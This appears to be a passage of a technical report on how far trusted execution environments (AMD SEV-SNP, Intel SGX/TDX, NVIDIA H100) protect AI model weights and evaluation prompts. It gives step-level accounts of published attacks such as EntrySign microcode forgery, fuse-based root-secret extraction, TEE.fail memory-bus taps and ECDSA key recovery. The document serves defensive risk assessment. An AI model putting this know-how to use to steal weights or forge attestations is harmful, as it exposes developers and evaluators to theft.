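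CMAC processes a message in blocks. If *M* is the next block, *C* is the result so far and *E* is encryption with the secret key, the next result is *E*(*C* ⊕ *M*), where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Suppose an attacker's patch has reached result *C′*, while AMD's genuine patch has result *T* at the next step. The attacker adds one more block:

*X* = *D*(*T*) ⊕ *C′*

*D* is decryption with the same key. The next result is *E*(*C′* ⊕ *X*) = *E*(*D*(*T*)) = *T*, as in the genuine patch. If the remaining blocks are also the same, the final fingerprint will match.

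Every Zen processor had to compute the same fingerprints, so AMD put the same key in all of them, and extracting it from one chip was enough. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's technical account of the flaw. In it, the researchers say they recognised the key from an old Zen 1 processor as the example key in a NIST standard, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With the key, they could forge public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and create patches that matched a signature AMD had issued for something else.

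This is strong evidence that secrecy hid an avoidable mistake. An outside reviewer with the source code could have searched for the key and found it in the standard. Publishing the code would not have guaranteed that anyone would look, but without it customers had only AMD's own review to rely on.

### What hostile microcode could do

An attacker needed administrator rights outside the virtual machine, which a cloud operator has, according to Google's advisory (in an earlier post by Solar Designer under the same title). The attacker did not need to open the server or find a mistake in the customer's program.

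To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers wrote microcode that made the random number instruction on Milan and the newer Genoa chips return 4 every time. The microcode also marked each number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it and the demonstration itself was harmless to a properly working enclave.

A hostile operator could have left out that marking. An enclave uses random numbers to generate its temporary key pair for key release. If those numbers came only from the altered instruction, the operator could calculate the same private key, record the developer's encrypted message and decrypt the key to the weights. Operating systems usually combine several sources of randomness, which would make this theft harder. But an operator who can change how the processor carries out instructions has other ways to attack, and AMD says the flaw could compromise both the secrecy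 and the integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

The launch hash would not expose this theft, because the software in the virtual machine would be exactly what the developer had approved.

### How AMD repaired the check

AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google reported the flaw. The companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025, and Google published its technical details and tools on 5 March. AMD did not add Zen 5 to its list of affected products until 7 April, with a fix for its Zen 5 server chips due that month.

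The new microcode replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. But an attacker could load hostile microcode before the new check was in place, so AMD also updated the secure processor's firmware. That firmware now installs the new check before the main cores can try to load a patch.

The repair depends on the computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update alone cannot complete it, because the server needs new start-up firmware. A machine with old start-up firmware cannot check the new signatures, so it cannot load AMD's newest microcode. On such a machine, an updated Linux system instead loads the last compatible version, from October 2025. The machine remains vulnerable to the EntrySign flaw and misses later microcode repairs.

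Linux can also check microcode patches against a list of approved hashes. This protects a server's owner from some intruders, but it doesn't protect a customer from the owner, who controls the operating system and can remove the list.

A remote customer can check for the repair in the attestation report. AMD's minimum security version for the SEV firmware is hexadecimal 18 (decimal 24) for Milan and hexadecimal 17 (decimal 23) for Genoa. The developer's key management system should refuse any report with a lower value. AMD's version-dependent signing keys should prevent an unpatched machine from reporting a falsely high version, but Shen and Qin have since found a way around that protection on Milan.

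### Forged versions on Milan

The chip starts with a 256-bit root secret and hashes it repeatedly to make a chain of weaker secrets. If *S*₂₅₅ is the root secret and *H* is the hash function, then:

*S*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives a secret derived from *S*ᵥ. Anyone who breaks version 10 can compute the secrets for all lower versions, but cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. The protection fails if someone obtains *S*₂₅₅, since every other secret can be computed from it.

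Shen and Qin obtained it through software alone. They first had to run their own code on the secure processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the firmware in encrypted form, so changing the decryption key changed the program without invalidating the signature. They searched for a key that turned the first four bytes of an old, genuine program into an instruction to jump elsewhere. This took about 2³² attempts, which usually ran in a few minutes. Controlling a second instruction would have taken about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but one jump was enough to reach code they had already left in memory.

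AMD had disclosed this decryption flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number, so an attacker who went back to the old firmware got only an old secret. Shen and Qin got around this by attacking the fuses that store the root secret. A fuse is a part of the chip that starts as a 0 and can be permanently changed to a 1. AMD blocked software from reading these fuses after start-up but not from writing to them.

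Their attack reads the secret one bit at a time:

1. The attacker tries to set one fuse to 1 and restarts the server.
2. If the chip's signing key changes, the fuse was a 0. If the key stays the same, the fuse was already a 1.
3. The attacker records the answer and moves to the next fuse.

The attack requires 256 restarts, which an operator could finish in about 21 hours if each takes five minutes. It leaves every fuse in the secret set to 1, so the chip can no longer sign with its original key. But the attacker has a copy of the original secret and can use it to forge reports from that chip.

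Shen and Qin also found a method that uses the fuses to make the chip accept firmware signed by the attacker. The attacker gives this firmware the version number 255 and receives a secret equivalent to the root. Either method lets the attacker forge a report for any version, including one AMD hasn't released. Checking for version 24 on Milan therefore no longer proves that the operator has repaired EntrySign.

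The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to rewrite its firmware storage, which server management tools can do remotely. AMD cannot repair the boot code in chips it has already sold. A developer should not put valuable weights on Milan machines unless it would trust the operator even without an enclave. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse attack only on Milan. They found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks this route into the secure processor, so an attacker would need another way in before trying to read those chips' fuses.

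### Other ways into AMD's enclaves

Researchers had already extracted AMD's root secrets in 2021 by fault injection. They disturbed the secure processor's voltage at a precise moment during startup, which made it skip a signature check and load their firmware. Unlike Shen and Qin's attack, this one requires physical access to the server.

The 2023 CacheWarp attack requires control of the hypervisor. According to AMD, an attacker could use the INVD instruction to interfere with how the processor writes cached data back to memory. An enclave could then lose its latest change and continue with an older value. For example, if a login program first stores 0 for "no error" and changes it to 1 after a wrong password, losing that change could let the attacker in.

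Attacks that use hostile interrupts also require a malicious hypervisor. An interrupt makes a processor stop its current work and run a routine that handles an event, such as the arrival of data. The hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to a virtual machine, so it can choose a damaging moment to send a false one. Unmitigated Risk lists Heckler and WeSee among the attacks that exploit the connection between an enclave and its hypervisor. SEV-SNP can restrict which interrupts the hypervisor sends, and newer AMD chips can filter them in hardware. However, Asad and colleagues point out that the attestation report does not directly cover the hardware filter. A developer has to check for it in the enclave's own configuration.

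*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at CISPA, a German security institute, describes an attack that also requires a malicious hypervisor, with a program running beside the enclave on the same core. The attack targets the part of the processor that tracks the stack, where a program stores temporary data and its place in the code. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to an undocumented setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. By changing it at the right moment, the attacker can make the enclave use the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction.

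The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit private key from a single faulty signature, bypassed password checks and ran code in the virtual machine's kernel. Running code in the kernel would be enough to read any weights or prompts the machine held. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before the public announcement. CISPA says operators can load them without restarting the server, so they are easier to install than the fix for EntrySign.

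*Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a malicious hypervisor can steal WebAssembly code, a compact program format that runs on many kinds of machine, from an enclave. The hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine through page faults and uses the memory addresses it can see to recover the code. The attack assumes that nobody has disguised the code or specially hardened the software that runs it. If a developer supplied inference code in this format, or an evaluator supplied grading code, the operator might still be able to recover it even if it was hidden from the other party.

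### HyperTheft and repeated ciphertext

An attacker can also learn from memory protected by SEV-SNP without altering anything. The memory controller encrypts each block using the virtual machine's key and the block's address, so a value produces different ciphertext at different addresses but the same ciphertext each time it is written to the same address. On chips that let the hypervisor read this ciphertext, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can detect when a value changes and when an earlier value returns.

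HyperTheft, the 2024 attack on model weights, used a ciphertext side channel of this kind. Unmitigated Risk does not say how large the network was or how much of it the attack recovered, so its account is not evidence that anyone could copy a frontier model this way.

This channel can expose weights, even though they do not change while a model runs, because the values calculated from them do. Suppose part of a model multiplies an input *x* by weights *w* and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and recognises the ciphertext for zero can infer that *w* · *x* ≤ 0. Each new input that the attacker knows gives another constraint on *w*. This example only illustrates how the leak could work. In practice, one encrypted block holds several values, which makes it harder to interpret.

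An attacker needs more information to steal a model with more weights, and large models do most of their calculations on a graphics processor, outside the memory this channel exposes. A small model running on the main processor is a more likely target. An evaluator's prompts may also be easier to attack, because the main processor often prepares the text before sending it to the graphics processor.

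AMD's response is ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading an enclave's encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues explain that current chips support it but the operator has to turn it on. The developer should make it a condition of launch and confirm it in the attestation report, since an operator could otherwise offer a chip that has the feature and leave it off. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone from using a physical device to read the ciphertext on its way to the memory modules.

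### Does identical firmware prevent targeting?

Trask and colleagues argue that an operator cannot aim firmware at one victim. Their argument depends on the firmware being "identical for every user of the hardware". They add that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version, so a customer can reject old versions. They apply both points to AMD as well as to Intel, whose processors the Gemini pilot used.

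EntrySign contradicts the claim about targeting, because an operator could have loaded its own microcode on a single server shortly before a particular evaluation, then restarted the server to remove it. Every other customer would have received AMD's microcode as usual. Firmware is identical for everyone only while the signature check works, and that check had failed on several generations of processor.

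The version check is a better defence. A developer can now demand a version that includes the EntrySign repair, which on Genoa should exclude any machine that still accepts forged microcode. But for at least 83 days before AMD released the repair, Google's researchers knew how to load their own microcode on AMD servers, and no developer could demand a repaired one. Google also rents out SEV-SNP machines, so during that period staff at a cloud operator had the ability that Trask and colleagues rule out. Nothing suggests that anyone misused it, and the researchers reported the flaw, but another operator might have kept it secret.

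Using the same firmware everywhere also makes a single discovery more useful to an attacker, who can study a cheap second-hand machine and then use the result on the server that holds the weights. EntrySign worked across generations because the chips shared a key, and Shen and Qin could attack Milan partly because all Milan chips share the key that protects their firmware.

Even without a flaw, the attestation report does not prove that every customer's firmware is the same. AMD's key for signing the report depends on the firmware's version number rather than its contents, and Shen and Qin note that AMD can release several programs under one number. A customer could therefore receive a special build, perhaps one that a government had ordered AMD to sign, and see the same version number as everyone else.

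Shen and Qin discuss deriving the key from a hash of the firmware. If AMD also published the approved hashes, customers could compare their firmware with them, though they still couldn't read it. Deriving the key this way would prevent AMD from releasing several builds under one version number. It would also prevent newer firmware from producing the keys of older versions, which SEV-SNP uses to support planned downgrades.

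## TEE.fail and the attacker who can touch the machine

Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor on an AMD server from reading an enclave's encrypted memory, but the ciphertext still travels between the processor and the memory modules. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that records this traffic and uses it to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, a conference poster about the work.

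### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's first version of SGX, made for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack. Its encryption included a value that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice to the same place gave two different ciphertexts. It also detected replay, in which an attacker puts an old ciphertext back into memory, by using a tree of counters with the top level kept inside the processor.

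Servers lost both protections because they were too slow for large enclaves. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) that customers had begun running whole applications in enclaves, which took far more protected memory. The processor had to make extra reads to fetch parts of the counter tree, and each new level of the tree multiplied the memory it could cover by eight.

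Server SGX raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. If each block of counters covers eight blocks of its own size, the old design would have needed four more levels in its tree to cover this 2,048-fold increase. The tree would also take up about a seventh (1/8 + 1/64 + …) of the memory it protects, or roughly 146 gigabytes for a terabyte.

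Intel therefore removed the tree and the changing value. If *P* is the data, *a* its address in memory, *K* the key and *n* a number that changes with every write, the difference is:

Original SGX: *C* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *n*, *P*)

Server SGX and TDX: *C* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *P*)

In the server version, the ciphertext *C* repeats whenever the same data is written to the same address under the same key. AMD's SEV-SNP has the same property. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for machines, calls this repetition a major root cause of both TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM.

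Intel disclosed this in a paper by its employees Johnson and colleagues, first published in March 2021. Their comparison lists no protection for server SGX against someone who uses hardware to alter or replay memory, and lists secrecy against a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once. Giving up physical protection for speed was reasonable for a cloud company that wanted to shut out its own administrators, but it is less suitable for an evaluation where the owner of the building may want to see the secrets.

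### How repeated ciphertext reveals a secret

Suppose an enclave holds the PIN 7277 and copies its digits one at a time to the same memory address. An attacker watching the connection to memory sees only ciphertext.

| Digit | Ciphertext on a server | Ciphertext with the original SGX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A9 | A9 |
| 2 | 3F | 3F |
| 7 | A9 | 61 |
| 7 | A9 | D0 |

On the server, the attacker learns that the first, third and fourth digits are the same and the second is different. With ten choices for the repeated digit and nine for the other, only 90 of the 10,000 possible PINs remain. If the attacker can also make the enclave copy digits he already knows into that place, he can write down the ciphertext for each of the ten digits and look up the PIN. With the original SGX, the repeated digit gives a new ciphertext each time, so the attacker learns nothing.

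Chuang and colleagues applied this idea to digital signatures. To make an elliptic-curve signature, a program picks a fresh secret number *k*. It works through *k* a few bits at a time, using each group to select an entry from a table. Constant-time code reads memory in the same order every time to hide which entry the program selects. But the selected entry still passes through memory, and its ciphertext reveals which one it is. If each group has four bits, there are 16 possible entries, and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 selections.

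The number *k* is as valuable as the signing key itself. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message, *n* a public constant and *d* the secret signing key, then:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the signing key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*

One signature is enough. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation.

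The method suits small values that are repeatedly written to the same address, so it is a poor way to copy model weights directly. The encryption works on 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, and each group of weights normally stays at its own address, so the attacker has nothing to compare it with. Prompts could be more exposed, because a program may write the numbers that represent successive pieces of text to the same address, like the digits of the PIN. The published demonstrations concern keys, though, and an attacker with a key to the weights would not need to copy the memory.

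### Keys from fully updated machines

In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key of Intel's provisioning certification enclave from a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. This program certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestation reports, and all SGX and TDX reports depend on it. With the extracted key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign a report for any program, even on a computer with no protection.

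The researchers also needed control of the server's operating system. Their device could watch only one of at least sixteen memory channels, so they had to steer the data they wanted onto that channel and control when the enclave ran. Someone who broke into a server room would not have that control, but the cloud operator does, and so does anyone who buys a server of the same type.

TEE.fail tested forged attestation reports against real services. One was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect the assembly of Ethereum transactions into blocks and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

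The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary programs in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications then passed the check for NVIDIA's protected mode while running outside any enclave. One was a front end for a language model, so a user who had checked the attestation could have sent private prompts to an unprotected machine.

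The researchers broke Secret Network by taking a private key directly from one node's enclave and using it to obtain the network's master key. They did not use an Intel signing key. Intel therefore could not solve the problem just by protecting its own signing programs better, because an attacker can target the customer's program instead.

The AMD result is narrower. On Zen 5 server processors with ciphertext hiding, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. They do not report taking AMD's attestation key, which belongs to the separate secure processor. A customer whose virtual machine is on the tapped server is at risk, but this result alone does not let an attacker elsewhere forge AMD attestation reports.

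Before TEE.fail, physical attacks on the memory connection were considered expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the unencrypted addresses an enclave used and worked out its memory access patterns. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, at least 170 times what they spent. AMD's 2020 argument from cost is now weak, although the attacker still needs skill and time with the machine.

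### Attacks that alter memory

In TEE.fail, the attacker only eavesdrops, but other attacks change where the processor's data goes. They do this by creating an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory. An attacker can use the second address to get around the rules that protect the first.

BadRAM, from 2024, creates aliases by making a memory module report that it is larger than it is. The Record's *BadRAM* calls it a $10 flaw and quotes David Oswald, one of the researchers, as saying that AMD built its technology assuming that no aliases exist. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists administrator rights on a machine with a non-compliant module and control of firmware updates as alternatives to physical access. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, and SEV-SNP now checks for aliases at startup.

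Battering RAM gets past such a check because its device behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. Intel confirms that the attack lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. On SEV-SNP, an attacker can corrupt memory or restore old contents.

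WireTap, an earlier attack by the group behind TEE.fail, used the same approach on older DDR4 memory. It extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand electronics costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SecurityWeek explains that TEE.fail's move to DDR5 matters because it extended the attack to TDX and to AMD machines with ciphertext hiding. A developer renting an enclave today would probably be offered one or the other.

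| Attack | Memory | Cost | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Modules whose record of their size can be rewritten | About $10 | False size creates aliases at startup | Overwrites the memory of SEV-SNP machines |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Device creates aliases after startup | Reads and writes SGX memory; corrupts or replays SEV-SNP memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Device records traffic | SGX attestation key |
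| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Device records traffic | Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports; signing keys inside SEV-SNP machines |

The price of the device is a poor guide to how dangerous these attacks are. Battering RAM's device is far cheaper than TEE.fail's, but it doesn't work on DDR5. These prices also don't account for the server, the labour or the risk of being caught in someone else's data centre.

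### Outside the vendors' guarantees

CyberInsider reports that the researchers told Intel, AMD and NVIDIA about TEE.fail between April and August 2025. Intel and AMD kept physical attacks like it out of scope, and AMD gave the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

Intel's 5th-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores have an integrity mode that offers some protection against Battering RAM. It stores a check code with encrypted data and can detect some changes. The mode gives no obvious protection against TEE.fail, because that attack doesn't change the data. The check code alone also doesn't prove that data is current, because an attacker might restore an old value along with its old code.

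NVIDIA's protected mode depends on an enclave on the main processor, so an attack on Intel's attestation can undermine that mode too. *Security Architecture*, part of a draft security standard for AI infrastructure, notes that commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. It says even NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's enclave to isolate memory and verify code.

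Asad and colleagues, in their 2026 primer on SEV-SNP, argue that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. This is right in that AMD never promised to stop them. But Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many customers use enclaves precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. An evaluator who sends secret questions to the model owner's data centre is one such customer.

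Existing machines are unlikely to be fixed. Intel told the researchers that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, says waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. AMD has not said whether the protections in its EPYC 9006 processors would stop TEE.fail.

### When one party is enough

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an enclave as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, and both from the customer who controls the data. Trask and colleagues rely on this separation when they say the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude. But an attacker who extracts the manufacturer's key from a machine doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation.

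A thief could buy a server with an Intel processor of a type the developer accepts, extract the processor's attestation key, and use it to forge a report and request the key to the weights. An attacker with an attestation key stolen through Foreshadow could forge a report in the same way. The developer's key management system would receive a genuine Intel certificate and a report listing current firmware and the right program hash.

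The developer doesn't know that a thief is requesting the key, and may believe that the approved enclave in a well-guarded data centre has restarted and requested its key again. The thief's main obstacle is getting the encrypted weights file, but if the thief is the cloud operator that stores the file, they already have it.

An attacker doesn't face even that obstacle in reading an evaluator's questions, because the evaluator encrypts them with whatever public key the forged report contains and sends them. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the machine, so the collusion claim would not have held even if the evaluators had verified Intel's signature themselves.

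Weaker forms of the claim still have some force. An operator who attacks only through software, on a machine with no usable flaw, still needs the manufacturer's help. A large cloud company can also give one group of employees control of the host's software and another group access to the building, so that an attack would require two employees to work together. Separating these roles is useful, but two employees of one company can conspire much more easily than two companies can. It also does nothing to stop someone who extracts a key from a server in a private workshop.

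An impostor has a harder task on newer AMD servers because TEE.fail did not extract their attestation key. Shen and Qin's attack extracts that key on the older Milan chips. A host who wants data from a confidential virtual machine on his own server may need only TEE.fail, if the program inside uses a key the way OpenSSL did.

### Guarded buildings and listed processors

Many customers keep their enclaves with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose defences against physical tampering are extremely robust, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). This is the best reply to concerns about TEE.fail, because an outsider would have to enter the building, find the right server, install a device unnoticed and also gain control of the host.

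A guarded building protects an enclave only if the enclave is inside it. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told the article's author, "We don't know where the hardware is." In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain that an ordinary attestation report certifies the processor and the software but gives no evidence of location. A service could therefore claim to use a reputable cloud while running its enclaves in a basement.

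Rezabek and colleagues propose checking the Intel report against evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component in many servers that records and signs hashes of the software a machine starts. The cloud provider issues the module's certificate. The customer asks for both the Intel report and the TPM's signed record, and checks that the hashes match and that both come from the same machine. A thief with only a stolen Intel key would then also need matching evidence from the cloud provider's hardware. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud with TDX. SEV-SNP lacks the registers their method needs to record software loaded after launch.

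The method keeps out an impostor elsewhere, but it does not protect anyone from the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues say so openly. They treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the assumption that a physical attack would cost the provider more in reputation and lost business than it could gain. In symbols, an attack is not worthwhile if

*qL* > *G*

where *q* is the chance that someone discovers it, *L* the resulting loss and *G* the gain.

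This inequality almost certainly holds for an ordinary customer's data, but frontier weights may raise *G* a great deal, and a device that reads data without altering it may keep *q* low. The calculation also differs for a dishonest employee, who might sell the weights and would not bear the company's loss. A cloud provider that develops its own models also has a competitive interest in a rival's weights on its servers.

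Chuang and colleagues suggest a register of approved processors as a stricter measure. Intel says machine owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates during attestation. *TEE Anchor* has organisations vouch for the machines. Several blockchain projects adopted location checks or registers after TEE.fail.

| What the developer's key management system requires | Who could still obtain the key to the weights |
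|---|---|
| Any valid Intel report for the approved program, on current firmware | Anyone with one extracted Intel key and a way to contact the system |
| A login issued for the evaluation as well | Someone who also has the login, such as an intruder or a dishonest employee |
| A processor on the register as well | Someone who has extracted the key of a listed processor |
| Matching evidence from the cloud provider's TPM as well | The cloud operator, or someone who can defeat both checks |

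A register would stop the thief with his own server, but only if nobody extracted keys from the listed processors before they reached the data centre. Intel's multi-processor servers allow a partial remedy. Johnson and colleagues explain that these machines generate shared platform keys during setup and can later delete them and generate new ones. A developer could ask for new keys once the machine is in the guarded room and list only the new certificate, so that any key stolen earlier would fail the check.

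### Why revocation comes too late

Intel's newer certificates identify each server's key, whereas early SGX used anonymous group signatures. A verifier can therefore reject one stolen key and still accept other servers' keys, but it must first learn of the theft, and a machine under a TEE.fail attack can keep its "up to date" rating throughout.

Trusted computing base recovery doesn't help much either, because the flaw is in the memory encryption. Even if the server derived a new key, anyone who still had the server and the device could extract it the same way.

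A lasting repair means changing how processors and memory work together. Encrypting memory with a value that changes on every write, as earlier designs did, would again stop the ciphertext from repeating. Chuang and colleagues list doing this for a terabyte of memory without the old loss of speed as an open research problem. Building the memory into the same package as the processor would leave no module to tap, but the amount of memory would be fixed and limited.

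*SecDDR* (2022) proposes putting a secret key in each memory module. Whenever the machine powers up, the processor and module would identify each other and agree on a shared key and a starting count, which they would use to encrypt the check codes sent between them. If a device redirected or replayed data, the codes would not match. Someone who only listens could still see when data repeats, so the design would need to be combined with encryption that varies between writes. A developer would also have to trust the maker of the memory modules, or whoever certifies them.

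### RAND's condition and who owns the room

RAND (2024) sets out five security levels for frontier weights and makes confidential computing part of level 4, which is meant to withstand state attackers. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. In their statements about TEE.fail, Intel and AMD effectively admit that the affected processors do not meet the physical-resistance condition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list for levels 4 and 5.

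Guards cannot fully replace the protection that current enclaves lack. RAND requires four independent security layers at level 4 and eight at level 5, and defines a layer as independent if it should stay secure even after all the others have failed. Once an attacker with a memory tap gets past the guards, a current enclave fails too, so the enclave and the guarded room do not count as two independent layers against this attack.

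RAND's requirements for the building also rule out most rented enclaves. At level 4, a cloud arrangement needs at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, which RAND suspects standard cloud services cannot provide. Level 5 adds supervised access for everyone and routine, rigorous device inspections. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which builds on RAND's work, aims for 2028 or 2029 and calls for tamper protection around the chips and memory that hold unencrypted data.

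A developer could meet more of these conditions in its own building, but the evaluator would then have to trust it not to tap the memory. For a two-week test on a handful of servers, the two sides could instead watch the room together. Each could inspect the machines before the test, put its own seals on them and refuse to send anything if a seal was broken. This would be awkward and slow, but it would protect both sides better than a signature from Intel or AMD alone, given the processors now on sale.

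## What NVIDIA's confidential computing protects and leaves exposed

Foreshadow, EntrySign and TEE.fail all attack a server's main processor. Large language models run mostly on graphics processors, so a developer also needs to know what happens to the weights there. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing. It receives the weights encrypted, but it stores them and calculates with them unencrypted.

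### The route into an H100

NVIDIA describes the procedure in outline on its developer site. Many of the details come from two papers by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University: Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which followed at the 2026 MLSys conference. The weights reach the H100 as follows:

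1. The host switches on the protected mode and resets the graphics processor, which erases its memory and sets up a hardware firewall. The weights are still encrypted in storage.
2. The graphics processor starts its internal controllers one after another, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This is secure boot. The weights have not moved.
3. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the graphics processor. The two sides derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine also checks the graphics processor's attestation report. The weights are still in storage.
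4. The developer releases the key to the weights, and the virtual machine decrypts the file. The weights are now in the clear inside the main processor and encrypted in the server's main memory.
5. The driver encrypts the weights with one of the 44 keys and puts them in a transfer buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can also read. It needs this buffer because the main processor does not let the graphics processor read the enclave's private memory. The weights are encrypted in the buffer and on the PCIe connection between the two chips.
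6. A copy engine in the graphics processor fetches the weights, checks that nobody has altered them, decrypts them and writes them to a protected region, which can take up about 90 per cent of the graphics memory. From here on the weights are in the clear.
7. The graphics processor's cores calculate with the unencrypted weights. Once they have used the protected region, the hardware blocks them from any memory outside it.
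8. When the work is finished, a reset deletes the keys and erases the memory.

NVIDIA measured transfer speeds of about 4 gigabytes a second on early H100 systems, so filling the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds. In a two-week test, the weights would be unencrypted in graphics memory for nearly all the remaining time.

The encryption on the PCIe connection is stronger in one way than the encryption of the server's main memory. It does not produce the repeated ciphertext that TEE.fail exploits, because NVIDIA's transfers use a counter that changes with every message. Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS*, a 2026 paper on the speed of these systems, explain why it must never repeat. The sender turns the key and the counter into a string of random-looking bits, *R*, and combines it bit by bit with the message *M*:

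*C* = *M* ⊕ *R*

If the sender used the same counter for two messages, *R* would be the same for both, and an eavesdropper could cancel it out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

As long as the encryption counter keeps changing, someone tapping the PCIe connection sees unrelated ciphertext even if the driver sends the same weights twice. If the counter repeated, the eavesdropper would learn how the messages differ without having the key. The counter also prevents an attacker from resending an old message, because that message no longer matches it.

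In protected mode, the H100 disables its performance counters, which record events inside the chip and could reveal something about a calculation. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that turns the counters back on and the protections off. According to the release notes from NVIDIA (2025), attestation fails in developer mode, but the chip is already marked as ready for work. In protected mode, a user can also set the ready mark by hand, so the mark does not show that anyone has checked the chip. A developer should release the key to the weights only after receiving valid reports for both the graphics processor and the main processor.

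### Encrypted memory or a firewall?

Recent papers disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts graphics memory (VRAM). *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) states that the mode "extends hardware-level memory encryption to GPU VRAM". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also states that the weights stay encrypted throughout, including in graphics memory. Both papers come from Confidential.ai, a company that develops enclave systems.

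Asad and Grunseid's remark that graphics memory is encrypted is wrong for the H100. NVIDIA says that the H100's memory is not encrypted and that the chip runs "plaintext code on plaintext data". Gu and colleagues also found in 2025 that the H100 protects its memory only by controlling access to it. Asad and Grunseid's own list of what the hardware encrypts includes bulk transfers, commands and the links between graphics processors, but not the graphics memory. They measured speed and did not test any security property, so their remark about memory is only background.

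NVIDIA leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted because its stacks of memory chips are in the same package as the cores. The H100 has no removable memory module that a device like TEE.fail's could tap. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA says its confidential computing mode is not meant to resist this attack.

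That judgement is reasonable for cheap attacks, but it is mostly an assumption. Yang and Jog trace it to Graviton, a 2018 research design, and adopt it because later work did. TEE.fail has already weakened AMD's similar argument about main memory. An attacker who got into the package would find the weights unencrypted. If the model were split across eight graphics processors, the attacker would have to open all eight to get the whole model.

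Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, includes chips with different kinds of memory. NVIDIA says in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to and from its memory, which sits outside the chip package. It mentions no such encryption there for the B200, the data-centre chip, which uses HBM. Tinfoil, in a June 2026 description that covers Blackwell, says that HBM is unencrypted. The weights are therefore almost certainly unencrypted in a B200's memory, although NVIDIA has stated this less explicitly than it did for the H100.

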